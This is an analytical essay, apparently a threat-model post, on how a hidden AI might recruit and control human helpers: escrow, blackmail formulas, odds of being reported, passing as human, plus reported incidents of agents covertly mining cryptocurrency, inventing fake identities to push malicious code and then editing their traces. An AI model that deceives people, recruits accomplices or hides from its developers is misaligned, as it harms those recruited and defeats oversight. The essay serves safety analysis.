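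Ten years later the idea still seems mostly theoretical. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026), a survey that Juels co-edited, discusses criminal contracts with an AI as judge under the heading "Future Risk". In its worked example, which is invented, somebody vandalises the Washington Monument with a giant red balloon. The editors might have missed a real contract, but they were well placed to hear of one.

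An AI judge would help with recognising success, since a language model can read a news report and an ordinary program can't. Allen and colleagues describe a test by Chainlink Labs on 1,660 questions from Polymarket, a website where people bet on future events. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, gave the right answer 89.3% of the time. Answers people submitted to the service that settles many such bets were right 98.2% of the time. On sports results the model was right 99.7% of the time, because official sources publish them. It did much worse on questions about timing or how often a politician would say a certain word. Current models would probably do better overall, but the test measured honest mistakes, and a person claiming a large reward would have a reason to plant false evidence.

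Secrecy is an even greater difficulty for an AI that wants to stay hidden. It would mostly want help that nobody notices, but a program that relies on the news can pay only for what the news reports. The AI could offer an automatic reward for a stolen file or key that a machine can check directly, but hardly for a discreet favour.

An episode in Paris in April 2026 shows how a payment can go wrong when it depends on one measurement. Polymarket settled bets on the city's temperature using a sensor at Charles de Gaulle Airport. *France investigates suspected tampering with weather sensors after Polymarket bets* (Kennedy, Courbebaisse and Baudier Kim, 2026) reports that on 6 April the sensor's reading jumped to 22°C in the evening, after an afternoon at about 18°C, and a user won $14,000. The reading jumped again on 15 April. NPR's *French police probe suspected weather device tampering after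 odd Polymarket bet* (2026) reports that an anonymous trader made $21,398 from a $119 bet that day, and that no other station in the area recorded the rise. Users suspected that someone had heated the sensor with a lighter or a battery-powered hairdryer. The French weather service complained to the airport police, who were still investigating in late April.

Polymarket switched to a sensor at another airport without reversing the payouts, according to the Greek newspaper Ta Nea (*Polymarket*, 2026). In July, France's gambling regulator ordered internet providers to block the site, citing weak integrity (Mamudi, *France blocks Polymarket citing weak integrity*, 2026).

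If somebody did heat the sensor, they risked up to seven years in prison under French law for about $20,000, with no recruiter and no promise from anybody, only a rule that whoever bet on the right number would be paid. An AI with money could in theory create the same incentive by betting heavily against an event it wanted, so that anyone who bet on the event and then caused it would collect. But it would also be paying bettors who were just lucky, and it couldn't control who acted or how.

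### An offer to a BBC journalist

Joe Tidy, a BBC cyber correspondent, describes in *'You'll never need to work again'* how a criminal tried to recruit him in July 2025. A stranger called Syndicate, later Syn, wrote to him on the messaging app Signal and offered 15% of a ransom for access to his work computer. Syn claimed to speak for Medusa, a ransomware group that breaks into organisations' computers and demands money. US authorities had linked Medusa to more than 300 victims over four years. After taking advice from a senior editor, Tidy played along. Syn raised the offer to 25% and talked of a ransom in the tens of millions.

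Tidy asked how he could know that Syn wasn't a child fooling around or someone trying to entrap him. Syn sent the address of Medusa's site on the dark web and invited him to make contact through the group's own channel. That was a sensible reply, because a passing impostor would not control that channel. Tidy then asked how he could be sure of the money. Syn offered a "trust payment" of 0.5 bitcoin, about $55,000, as a deposit on a criminal forum where Medusa advertised for recruits. The deposit would guarantee Tidy at least that sum once he handed over his login details. Tidy does not report that the group ever made the deposit.

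If the group had made the deposit, Tidy would have known that somebody had $55,000 and was willing to tie it up. That would have ruled out children fooling around, but not the police. The deposit also covered only a small part of the offer. A quarter of a $10 million ransom would be $2.5 million, and he would have had only Syn's word for the remaining $2,445,000. He would also have had to trust the forum's administrator, a stranger who already did business with Medusa and would have judged any dispute.

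The deposit would not have reduced his risk of being caught. If losing his job, his reputation and possibly his freedom would have cost him $2 million, then $55,000 justified at most a 2.75% chance of being caught. Some employees do accept such offers, and some get caught. A few days before the message, news came that an IT worker in Brazil had been arrested for selling his login details to hackers, which police said led to a loss of $100 million.

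When Tidy stalled, the group tried to get in without his agreement. His phone filled with requests to approve a login, a technique that relies on the victim eventually pressing "accept" by mistake or to make the requests stop. If he had, the criminals would have got access without paying him. The deposit protected him against a recruiter who took his password and refused to pay, but not against one who got in without making a deal. The BBC cut his account off from its systems. Syn apologised for the team, said the offer still stood and, after a few days without a reply, deleted their own account.

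The approach is one case, and Tidy never meant to accept, so it can't show whether deposits persuade people. Syn named two companies where insiders had supposedly taken a deal, but Tidy had only Syn's word for that.

### What secure payment changes in the model

In the model of acceptance, a recruit agrees when pW > c + qL. Good escrow brings p, the chance of being paid, close to 1, but it doesn't change q, the chance of disaster, or L, the resulting loss.

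Suppose that the only danger is a trap, let s be its probability, and ignore c. With perfect escrow the recruit is paid unless it is a trap, so he accepts when (1 − s)W > sL, which is the same as

s < W/(W + L)

Without escrow, suppose he thinks that even a genuine recruiter would pay only half the time. His expected pay halves, so W/2 takes the place of W. For a loss of $2 million, the highest suspicion he can tolerate is:

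| Pay W | Recruiter pays half the time | Perfect escrow |
|---|---|---|
| $55,000 | 1.4% | 2.7% |
| $500,000 | 11% | 20% |
| $1,000,000 | 20% | 33% |
| $2,000,000 | 33% | 50% |

Escrow therefore helps, and for the smaller sums it nearly doubles the level of suspicion a recruit can tolerate. But using a criminal forum's escrow may also make him more suspicious, because the police watch those forums and a human escrow holder is one more person who knows about the deal.

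Secure payment matters more for long jobs that look harmless. Suppose a recruit who values a week of his time at $1,500 is offered $2,000 to spend a week assembling equipment. He sees no danger, so q is zero, but he needs p to be above 0.75. He would probably refuse an unknown employer who promised to pay at the end. With the $2,000 in escrow, he has no reason to refuse. An AI that hid the purpose of the work could then hire him, and he would have to trust it only about that purpose.

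### Rewards promised after a takeover

None of these arrangements can secure a reward that arrives only after an AI has taken power. By then, the AI could override whoever or whatever held the payment, whether a bank, a forum administrator or a network of computers running a program. The recruit could not appeal to a court or put pressure on the AI by withholding further help. Once the AI no longer needed people, it would also have no practical reason to protect its reputation.

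One argument for trusting the promise is that keeping it would be cheap. For an AI that controlled the world economy, the $8 million reward calculated earlier would be less than one ten-millionth of a year's output, so even a slight preference for keeping its word might be enough. But the recruit has to judge whether the AI has that preference, knowing that it is deceiving or defying the people who built it. He could test it with small promises, but an AI planning to cheat him later would keep those too.

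The size of the reward is also uncertain, because it depends on how much better the AI would treat the recruit than people who had not helped. If the AI meant to treat everybody well, or to kill everybody, he would gain nothing by helping.

A recruit who sees a one in twenty chance that an AI will keep its promise of $8 million later should prefer anything over $400,000 in escrow today, so an AI with money would do better to pay now. An AI that offers only a share in the future either has no money or hopes to find people who already believe it will win.

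### How an AI comes to hold money

Banks have to identify their customers, and an AI system has no identity to show them. With cryptocurrency, as Allen and colleagues note, anyone who can run the software can create an account and move funds without registering. Whoever has the account's secret key controls it, and a program can use a key as well as a person can.

*Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* (Marino and Juels, 2025) describes how common this has become. Free toolkits let AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) run accounts and publish smart contracts. Payment companies have agreed on standards that let agents pay in stablecoins, the tokens Rentahuman.ai uses to pay its workers. Visa, Mastercard and others also let agents make purchases, but on behalf of a consumer.

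Agents have also made money. The best-known, Terminal of Truths, received an account containing a new token and promoted it until the holding was worth more than $1 million on paper, though selling that much of the token would probably have pushed the price down. Researchers at the Chinese company Alibaba found that an agent they were developing had opened hidden network connections and started to mine cryptocurrency. The amount matters less here than the fact that nobody had told it to do this.

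Other AI agents have lost money through mistakes and attacks. One, called Lobstar Wilde, tried to tip someone $100 but sent tokens worth $450,000. An attacker took $100,000 from another, AIxbt, by sending it a disguised command. A recruit might therefore find it easier to trick an AI into paying than to do the work, so escrow would protect an AI recruiter too.

Marino and Juels argue that automatic payment would make it easier for a harmful agent to attract collaborators, who distrust each other and can't go to court. They add that a reward locked in a smart contract could keep attracting people after the agent was shut down. The contract would pay without the agent, which answers one doubt from the discussion of reputation, that an AI may not last long enough to keep its word. They argue from how the technology works and from an imagined scenario, not from a real case.

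Cryptocurrency payments are still subject to some control. Exchanges that turn cryptocurrency into ordinary money often have to identify their customers, and stablecoin issuers can freeze or confiscate tokens. Most blockchains are public, so investigators can follow a payment from account to account and sometimes identify an account's owner. Enforcement is uneven, however, and stablecoins are still popular with money launderers.

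These controls affect the recruit at least as much as the AI. An AI can keep its money in tokens indefinitely and spend it on computing power from sellers who accept them, but a recruit needs ordinary money for expenses such as rent. Nobody is likely to ask where he got $25 for an errand. If he earns $500,000 for a theft, the escrow may pay him in full and on time, but he will still need a bank or exchange that doesn't ask where the money came from, or a convincing explanation for one that does.

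## What a recruiter nobody can find is able to enforce

Escrow can assure a recruit that his pay exists, but it only partly protects the recruiter, because the recruit might still talk or run off with something he is carrying. Criminals who know each other deal with this by punishing people who let them down. An anonymous recruiter usually has little power to do that, though he is hard to punish himself.

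### What punishment does for a criminal deal

Criminals have traditionally used violence to make partners keep their promises, and some gangs sell that enforcement as a service. Lusthaus cites research on Russia in the 1990s, where businesspeople often preferred a mafia group's protection to the state's commercial court. If both sides in a dispute had protectors, the protectors held an "outlaw court", sometimes with professional lawyers.

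Fear of punishment can be added to the condition for staying honest. Let V be what a good name is worth to the recruit, d the chance that the recruiter could find and punish him, and H the harm he would suffer. He keeps his word when

V + dH > G

where G is again what he would gain by cheating. Someone hired for a single job has no name to protect, so V is zero. Suppose he is carrying $50,000 that belongs to a gang. If the gang knows his street and his family, he might put d at 0.4, and he might give up $200,000 to avoid what it would do to him. Then dH is $80,000, and he delivers the money. If he thinks the owner could never reach him, d is zero and he has no selfish reason to deliver it.

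Punishment also keeps recruits silent, which escrow does badly. A recruiter can hold back the pay until the job is done, but a recruit may still talk years later. The recruiter could pay for silence in instalments. At $2,000 a month, with a 0.95 chance each month that the next payment will come, the future payments are worth $38,000 to the recruit. That might keep him from gossiping, but it is not nearly enough if he is facing ten years in prison and can shorten the sentence by naming his employer.

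### What is left online

Online criminals rarely know where their partners live, so they use other sanctions. The simplest is to stop dealing with the cheat. According to Lusthaus, they also flood each other's computers with traffic to knock them offline, publish a cheat's real name and details ("doxing"), or make a false emergency call that sends armed police to his home ("swatting"). Some people sell these attacks. Doxing can lead to an arrest, which makes it the closest substitute for violence.

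Forums also ban members, which destroys the reputation attached to a nickname, and have sections where members name cheaters in public. A former Ukrainian police officer told Lusthaus that the arbitrator on Russian-speaking forums is often an independent specialist who works across several sites. The arbitrator reads chat logs, may test the disputed software himself, and usually expels whoever is at fault.

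These sanctions are weaker than they sound. Lusthaus and Dupont classified 160 disputes on Darkode. Administrators banned the accused in about 20, suspended him in two and made him compensate the accuser in 15. The other 123 had no clear outcome of this kind, though some of the accused may have been innocent, and members may have settled other cases privately. Ivan, the former malware trader, once paid a programmer in full upfront when the man had asked for only 30% in advance. If the programmer had kept the money and done no work, Ivan could have ruined his reputation. But Ivan said he would probably just have accepted the loss, since complaining on a forum would not have helped him.

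An AI could use most of these sanctions as well as a person can, but many of them wouldn't work on the people it would want to recruit. For example, a clerk with access to a safe doesn't use criminal forums, so a ban from one wouldn't affect him. The AI could also pay somebody to hurt a disloyal recruit. But that person would be another recruit, taking a greater risk for the same unseen employer, and the AI would be no more able to enforce his loyalty than the clerk's.

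### Exposure and blackmail

The recruiter probably knows the clerk's name, his employer and any family he has, because it chose him for his job. Two anonymous traders cannot expose each other, but an AI that approaches a known employee can expose him while staying hidden. Once he has done something illegal, it also has evidence against him, which gives it the strongest hold an anonymous recruiter can have.

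Besides trusting the blackmailer to leave him alone if he obeys, as mentioned earlier, the recruit has to believe that it will expose him if he refuses. Let p be the chance he gives to the first and m the chance he gives to the second. Let E be what exposure would cost him and X what the new task would cost him, including its risks. If he refuses, he expects to lose mE. If he obeys, he loses X and still expects to lose (1 − p)E. He therefore obeys when

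X < (m + p − 1)E

If exposure would cost him $200,000 and he thinks m is 0.9 and p is 0.6, he will accept a task that costs him up to $100,000. If he thinks both are 0.5, he won't do anything, because he is as likely to be exposed if he obeys as if he refuses.

An AI would have trouble with both p and m. A blackmailer can't prove that it has deleted every copy of a message, so p depends on its word alone, and each new crime gives it more to threaten with. As for m, a gang beyond the reach of the police loses little by exposing a recruit, but an AI with a plan still under way might lose the plan. The police would question the recruit, and he would have good reason to tell them who hired him. The threat is most believable once the AI no longer needs the recruit or no longer cares about secrecy.

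The recruit can also confess before the AI exposes him. If he has passed on one harmless document, apologizing to his employer may do him less harm than the next task would. After three thefts it probably won't. Blackmail therefore works best on people who are deeply involved, and it doesn't help the AI recruit someone who has just received its first message and done nothing wrong.

Criminals who meet in person have this kind of hold over each other from the start. Lusthaus quotes the sociologist Diego Gambetta, who wrote that among people who must hide their identity, showing one's face is "like giving a hostage". Each could identify the other to the police, so both have a reason to behave. An AI has no face to show, but it could give the recruit a similar hold by proving which system it is, since he could then get it shut down by telling its developer. An AI that needed to stay hidden would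 have good reason not to do this.

### Why so many of these groups know each other in person

If personal ties solve problems that online sanctions don't, we would expect criminals to use them even when they could work entirely online, and many do. Lusthaus told Oxford University that he was most surprised by how many cybercriminals knew each other in person. Some had met online and then arranged to meet face to face, while others already knew each other when they started a scam.

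Lusthaus studied this in Romania with Federico Varese, an Oxford criminologist. Online fraudsters there specialise in selling nonexistent cars on eBay and similar sites. *Offline and Local* describes two visits, in September 2014 and March 2015, and interviews with 17 people, including police officers, a journalist, a hacker and a former cybercriminal. Lusthaus and Varese also counted 278 computer fraud decisions by Romanian appeal courts from 2008 to 2010. The court at Pitești, whose district includes the small city of Râmnicu Vâlcea, made 75 of them, about twice as many as the court in Bucharest. Police attention affects such counts, but the gap fits what people told them about the city.

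One team there advertises the cars and deals with buyers, while helpers known as "arrows" collect the buyers' money abroad and move it back to Romania. An arrow could keep the money, so it matters that he is often a school friend of the person who sent him. According to Oxford University's *Cybercriminals are not as anonymous as we think*, one interviewee said that a scam had spread between neighbours "like a disease". Some interviewees also suggested that criminals had used violence against people who reported them.

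According to *Cybercrime as a local phenomenon* (Lusthaus and Varese, Oxford University Press, 2017), local ties also help fraudsters avoid arrest. Where institutions are weak, fraudsters pay corrupt officials or rely on influential acquaintances for protection. In December 2014, Romanian police arrested the deputy head of Râmnicu Vâlcea's force and accused him of passing confidential information to criminals. A stranger writing from an unknown account would struggle to arrange this kind of protection, or to show a recruit that he had it.

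Larger studies of police cases support the same conclusion as the pilot study, which covered only one country that might be unusual. *Cybercriminal networks, social ties and online forums* (Leukfeldt, Kleemans and Stol, 2017) examined 18 Dutch investigations of groups that stole from bank customers using fake messages or malicious software. Social ties were important to how most of the groups formed and grew, though some used forums to find partners or specialists.

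The researchers then reconstructed another 22 networks: nine from British investigations, ten from American ones and three from German ones. Leukfeldt, Kleemans and Stol (2016), in *Origin, growth and criminal capabilities of cybercriminal networks*, relied for these mainly on interviews with investigators and prosecutors, because they had no access to the police files. They could establish how 21 of the networks had formed:

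| How the network formed and grew | Networks |
|---|---|
| Entirely through people who knew each other | 8 |
| Through people who knew each other, with forums used to find specialists | 8 |
| Mainly through forums | 5 |

In the 16 networks that began with personal ties, the members had grown up together, committed earlier crimes together or been in the same prison. A motorcycle club managed the people who moved money for a group in Berlin. The case most relevant to an AI recruiter is a group from the Nigerian immigrant community in London. Its leaders bought their malware through a forum, where they could deal with a stranger, but they found bank employees within their own community who raised the transfer limits on victims' accounts. Those employees took the kind of risk that an AI recruiter would ask an employee to take.

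A third study, *Cybercriminal networks in the UK and Beyond* (Lusthaus, Kleemans and colleagues, 2023), compared ten closed investigations in Britain and elsewhere. It again found local and offline elements. Commonly, one part of a network ran the scam and another handled the money.

These studies cover only groups that the police investigated. Leukfeldt and colleagues found their foreign cases through contacts in specialist police units, who may have directed them to spectacular ones. Groups that never meet may be harder to catch, in which case 16 out of 21 overstates the share of networks built on personal ties. The cases are good evidence that criminals with access to forums often prefer people they know, but weaker evidence about why. The figures don't show that punishment is the reason. Criminals may work with old friends because they already know them and know they are short of money.

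### Groups that never meet

Other groups manage without any of this. Lusthaus cites the groups behind the 2021 ransomware attacks on Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel pipeline company, and Kaseya, a software supplier, as an example of large-scale cooperation. Groups like these often work with affiliates, who break into victims' systems using the group's malware and take a share of the ransom. Members and affiliates may live in different countries and know each other only by nickname.

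Leukfeldt and colleagues describe smaller examples, including a network in which two programmers met in a chat group about coding and later found two more on other forums. According to the investigator, they had never met in real life, yet they worked together for a long time and sold the malware they wrote. Forums played some part in 18 of the 22 networks. The researchers think that access to a forum lets a few core members, or even one person, operate internationally.

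The kind of work these networks did probably explains much of their success. Buyers can test malware and stolen card numbers, and ransomware partners need each other again for the next victim. An AI could hire programmers on the same terms. But many of the tasks it couldn't do itself require a person in a particular place to handle something valuable or keep a secret. For those jobs, members of the networks tended to use people they knew.

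In the largest thefts that Leukfeldt and colleagues studied, groups that had stolen millions of card details also sold them through layers of intermediaries rather than directly on forums. One group, whose members knew all five of their wholesalers offline, sold to them in bulk.

### When the administrator is an FBI agent

Police can also easily join an anonymous market. In the mid-2000s, the FBI agent Keith Mularski joined DarkMarket, then perhaps the leading English-language cybercrime forum, under the nickname Master Splyntr. He became an administrator, and arrests followed. The US Secret Service had already run an informant inside the forum's predecessor, ShadowCrew.

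Mularski's rank matters as much as his presence, because administrators on English-language forums commonly settle disputes and often hold money in escrow. The person who assures a recruit that his pay is safe may be the one who will arrest him, even if that person has behaved well under one name for years.

Lusthaus regards the loss of trust as a larger effect of the operation than the arrests. Many experienced criminals left the large markets for smaller groups whose members they could vet more closely. This is better evidence that fear of strangers matters than the counts of networks are, because the same people changed their behaviour when the danger became obvious. But the effect was limited. Darkode opened in 2008 and ran for seven years, though its administrators also suspected undercover members and banned accounts they thought didn't belong to real criminals.

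The earlier formula for perfect escrow shows what a publicised infiltration costs an honest recruiter. A recruit who would lose $2 million in a trap accepts only if the pay exceeds sL/(1 − s), where s is the chance that the offer is a trap:

| Chance of a trap (s) | Lowest pay that would tempt him |
|---|---|
| 2% | about $41,000 |
| 10% | about $222,000 |
| 30% | about $857,000 |

A news story that raised his estimate from 2% to 10% would make him more than five times as expensive. An AI would pay this premium even if the police had never posed as an AI, because the recruit can't tell who or what is writing to him. The premium might be smaller in some respects. Some criminal sites gave a "trusted member" label to users who could prove they were criminals. Officers have rules to follow, so this test is harder for them than for an AI that ignored its own rules. But an AI that committed a crime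 to prove itself would leave evidence of what it was doing.

### Whether the recruiter can trust the recruits

The people a recruiter approaches may also report it. According to US prosecutors, a Russian named Egor Kriuchkov travelled to Nevada in the summer of 2020, met a Tesla employee several times and offered him $1 million to put malicious software on the company's network. The employee told Tesla, which told the FBI. Agents arrested Kriuchkov that August, and the United States deported him after he pleaded guilty in 2021.

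Kriuchkov could meet the employee in person, which an AI could not do, and his offer was large. None of this helped, because the employee had not yet done anything wrong and had little to lose by reporting the offer. One case can't show how often people report such offers, and those who accept in secret are much less likely to make the news. But it does show why the first approach is the most dangerous moment for a recruiter, which has to reveal some of what it wants to a person it has no hold over.

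Suppose each person approached reports the offer with probability r, independently of the others. The chance that nobody reports after n approaches is

(1 − r)ⁿ

If r is 2%, the recruiter has about a 36% chance of getting through 50 approaches and a 13% chance of getting through 100. The 2% is only an illustration, because people who quietly ignore an offer leave no record to count. If r is 0.5%, the chance of getting through 100 approaches is 61%, and if r is 10%, the chance of getting through ten is about 35%.

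The number of people the recruiter must approach depends on how many accept. Let a be the chance that a person accepts and r the chance that they report the approach. People who do neither don't affect the outcome, so the chance of finding a willing recruit before anyone reports is a/(a + r). For k recruits it is (a/(a + r))ᵏ, assuming that people who accept don't report later.

| People who accept for each one who reports | One recruit | Two recruits | Ten recruits |
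|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 33% | 11% | 0.002% |
| 1 | 50% | 25% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 91% | 83% | 39% |

The ratio of acceptances to reports matters more than either rate alone. In the earlier example of a million approaches, one person in 100,000 accepted and one in a thousand went to the police, so the recruiter had about a 1% chance of finding one recruit before someone reported it. A recruiter that chose people with debts or grudges could raise the acceptance rate and perhaps lower the reporting rate. That would help a lot if it needed one or two helpers, but if it needed ten, someone would probably still report it first unless acceptances greatly outnumbered reports.

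This calculation has several weaknesses. The most obvious is that it assumes someone acts on every report. Employees of large companies receive fraudulent messages constantly, and a manager may delete a report of a strange job offer without reading it closely. If someone acts on only one report in ten, a 2% reporting rate has the same effect as a 0.2% rate, and the recruiter's chance of making 100 approaches without anyone acting on a report rises from 13% to 82%.

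Investigators may also fail to connect reports about the same recruiter. Suppose they would recognise a campaign only after three reports. With 100 approaches and r at 2%, the chance of fewer than three reports is about 68%. An AI that wrote to each person from a new account, in a different style, would make the reports harder to connect. But a messaging company that receives one complaint may be able to find other accounts run from the same machines, and an AI that operates on its developer's computers may leave records of every message it sent. The developer might start searching those records after a single credible complaint.

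Recruiters also face different consequences when they are reported. Kriuchkov went to prison because he was in the United States, while the criminal who approached the BBC's Joe Tidy just deleted an account. An AI running on servers that nobody had linked to it would be in a similar position to that criminal, and could treat each report as a minor setback. If its developer could identify it and shut it down, a single report might end the scheme, and the AI would have to be far more careful than a ransomware gang.

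The formula also assumes that people decide independently. If employees of one company have all heard the same warning, most of them may report, while at another company nobody does. Suppose a recruiter doesn't know which kind of company it is approaching, and r is equally likely to be zero or 4%. The average is still 2%, but the chance of getting through 50 approaches is about 56%, up from 36%. The recruiter can then learn from the first few approaches how later ones are likely to go, though it may not find out that someone has reported it until it is too late.

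Finally, r hardly applies to a person who doesn't know what he is taking part in. The Tesla employee understood that he was being asked to attack his employer, but a man paid to collect a parcel knows of no crime to report and would feel silly calling the police. He also has no reason to keep the job secret, so he may tell his friends about it or answer a detective's questions freely, and nobody can blackmail him with it.

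## Passing as a human being

The man paid to collect a parcel probably assumes that a person hired him. Most people assume the same about anyone who writes to them under a human name. Premise 4 of the sceptics' argument is that an AI has no face, name, record or accountability, but a recruit who takes the AI for a person will assume it has all four. How much this helps the AI depends on how long the pretence lasts and what the recruit thinks to check.

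### Text

In the test Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a judge exchanges written messages with a person and a machine and has to say which is the person. In earlier trials of this format with older language models, judges spotted the machine more than 90% of the time.

*Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) reported a very different result. The researchers recruited 126 psychology students and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each judge chatted for five minutes, on a split screen, with another participant and an AI system. The researchers told some of the models to play a shy young person who uses internet slang. Judges picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5, playing this part, over the real human in 73% of its games.

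Five minutes is short, so Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, added a 15-minute version with 205 new participants from Prolific. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, and GPT-5 took its place. The longer results come from Dolan (2026), in *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans*. The table shows how often judges took each system for the human:

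| System | Students, 5 minutes | Prolific, 5 minutes | Prolific, 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | |
| GPT-5 with persona | | | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without persona | 26% | 47% | |
| ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot | 18% | 27% | 17% |

LLaMa's drop from 65% to 56% among Prolific participants suggests that extra time helps judges a little, but these judges still did no better than guessing. The students did better than the Prolific participants, possibly because they could ask each other about campus life. Similarly, a recruit might catch an impostor who claims to work in his building by asking about the place.

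Judges mostly made small talk, which helped them little. They were most accurate when they typed nonsense or tried commands such as "ignore all previous instructions", but few did.

The models needed the persona, which the researchers had chosen after trying five prompts on seven models. When told only to convince the judge that they were human, the models usually failed. Bergen thought they could appear human but were less able to work out for themselves how to do it. An AI recruiter would have to work this out on its own.

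A less widely spoken language doesn't seem to help people much in spotting a model. In *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026), the researchers expected Finnish judges to spot one because of the language and the cultural knowledge involved, but of 36 final verdicts, 17 were right, 16 were wrong and three were undecided.

These tests are harder for the model than real life in one respect, because the judges knew that one of the two was a machine and could compare it with a real person. In other respects they are much easier. A judge who mistakes the machine for the person hasn't trusted it with anything and loses nothing by being wrong. The median conversation was 22 messages long, so the model had little to remember and few chances to contradict itself. It also never had to explain why it couldn't meet in person.

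An AI passing as a human could lose people's trust over several months even if it is unlikely to be exposed on any given day. If each day of contact carried a 2% chance of a slip that permanently exposed the AI, it would have an 87% chance of getting through a week but only a 16% chance of getting through three months. Nobody knows the real daily risk, which would depend on whether people treat slips as proof or forgive them.

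### A week of friendly messages

The best evidence about longer contact comes from research on romance-baiting, a fraud in which a stranger builds a friendship or romance by text and then steers the victim into a fake investment. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed five victims and 145 people who had worked in these operations, most of whom had been trafficked into the work. In one division of about 300 staff in Myanmar, 87% did nothing but find targets and win their trust, mostly by following scripts. All 34 insiders interviewed from late 2024 said they used ChatGPT every day, for example to translate messages or draft replies.

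The researchers then tested whether a language model could build trust on its own. They recruited 36 volunteers from a university community and its networks, used four in a pilot and enrolled the other 32. Ten of the 32 withdrew, for reasons the researchers say were unrelated to the study, which left 22 people from 12 countries. The volunteers thought the research was about how people form relationships online. For seven days, each chatted on WhatsApp with two partners, for at least 15 minutes a day with each. They believed both partners were people, but one was an AI agent.

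Both partners followed a one-week plan based on real scam playbooks, kept the friendship platonic and communicated only by text. The human partners were university staff with six hours of training. The agent ran mainly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025. Additional software split the agent's replies into short messages, added typing errors and delays, summarised each day's chat for the agent to use later, and prompted the agent to write first after a long silence. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app.

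About 46% installed the app that the AI recommended, and 18% installed the one that the human recommended. With 22 volunteers, that is ten people against four. Volunteers also rated their trust in each partner on standard questionnaires:

| Measure | Higher for | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional trust | AI | 0.004 |
| Feeling of connection | AI | 0.020 |
| Reliability | AI, but not clearly | 0.076 |
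| Trust in an online partner | AI, but not clearly | 0.085 |
| Overall trust | AI | 0.007 |

The AI had a clear advantage in warmth but not in reliability. This matters for recruitment because a recruit who works for pay needs a reliable recruiter, while one who acts out of affection may not care whether the recruiter is reliable.

The sample was small, the two apps were different (a puzzle game and a productivity tool), and installing a free app risks almost nothing. The volunteers also had to keep talking, but a real target can ignore the first message. The comparison probably favors the AI, because the human partners were doing an assigned job, whereas real scammers have months of practice and may face violence if they fail. Volunteers sent the AI roughly 70% to 80% of their messages, which suggests the human partners were less attentive. The study is good evidence that an AI can keep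 up a friendship for a week, but weak evidence that it does so better than a skilled person.

Volunteers readily forgave the AI's mistakes. When it forgot one person's name and introduced itself twice to another, they accepted excuses such as "Sorry, I am so forgetful today". Some suspected it was an AI and asked, but nearly all of those who asked decided it was a person. One volunteer wrote afterwards, "I can't believe my new friend wasn't real."

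When the researchers revealed that one partner had been an AI, 20 of the 22 volunteers picked the right one. The chance of getting 20 or more right by guessing is about 1 in 16,500, so the volunteers had noticed enough to tell the partners apart but hadn't used it until they were asked. Gressel and colleagues attribute the result to hindsight, but hindsight alone wouldn't make people right. Knowing that exactly one partner was an AI also made the question much easier than the one a recruit faces.

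Asking an AI whether it is one doesn't help if it intends to lie. Gressel and colleagues gave the agent's instructions to models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and asked each model five direct questions, such as "Are you a bot?", 20 times. No model admitted to being an AI. All three models date from 2024 or 2025, and developers may have tightened their rules on this since, but an AI acting against its developers would be unlikely to follow those rules.

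Insiders from the fraud gangs said that once a victim trusts the persona, a senior specialist takes over from the machines or junior staff to get the money, because that stage requires improvising and reading the victim's reactions. Asking someone to take a serious risk is more like that stage than like a week of friendly chat.

### Voice and live video

A recorded voice is now almost as easy to fake as text. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, found that listeners mistook a cloned voice for the real person's about 80% of the time and recognised an AI voice as artificial only about 60% of the time. Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025), in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, used a commercial service to clone voices from about four minutes of recordings per speaker. Listeners judged 58% of the clones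 and 62% of the real voices to be human. But they heard single sentences, and the researchers had cut breaths and stumbles from the real recordings, which removed some of the evidence that a person was speaking.

Spoken conversation was much harder for machines, at least until recently. For *Human or Machine?*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) recorded short dialogues between people and nine systems that listen and reply in speech. Online, 397 people judged these recordings and recordings of two humans talking. These judges called the systems human between 7% and 31% of the time, and called real people human 87% of the time in English and 70% in Chinese. The systems understood the conversation well, but their rhythm was too regular, they misplaced stress, and they rarely hesitated or drew breath.

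Li and colleagues finished collecting these judgments in September 2025, so newer systems may do better. The judges also couldn't interrupt or ask questions, because they were listening to a recording. The researchers had evened out the pauses between turns, and those pauses might give a machine away on a live call. Judges most familiar with AI were right 78.8% of the time, compared with 64.2% for the least familiar.

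Most of the public evidence about live video comes from fraud. At least three-quarters of the 34 recent insiders told Gressel and colleagues about faked faces or voices, typically in short "verification" calls using software that puts another face over the caller's. In a bigger case, described by Hong Kong police in early 2024, an employee of a multinational company paid out about $25 million after a video meeting with a faked chief financial officer and other faked colleagues. He already trusted the people being imitated, so a faked stranger might not have persuaded him. Human criminals ran the fraud in both cases, so neither shows that an AI could get through a long, unscripted video call on its own.

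### Invented people with a past

A lasting persona can build up a record as well as a name, as the xz contributor did over about two years. In July 2026, AI agents tried something similar in a few days during a cybersecurity challenge at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of the challenge with seven models. In ten of the runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions aimed at real people or organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

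In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It created several fake identities to press a maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused. When someone challenged the proposal in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under a new identity. AISI found no evidence that the episode harmed anyone.

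AISI had given the agents open internet access, turned off the developers' cyber-misuse filters and not told the agents to avoid deceiving people. In some runs, an error in the instructions led the agent to believe that the task had no permitted solution. AISI also can't say when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people. But nobody told the agent to invent identities. That partly answers Bergen's doubt about whether models can work out on their own how to seem human, although the identities didn't convince the person the agent needed to convince.

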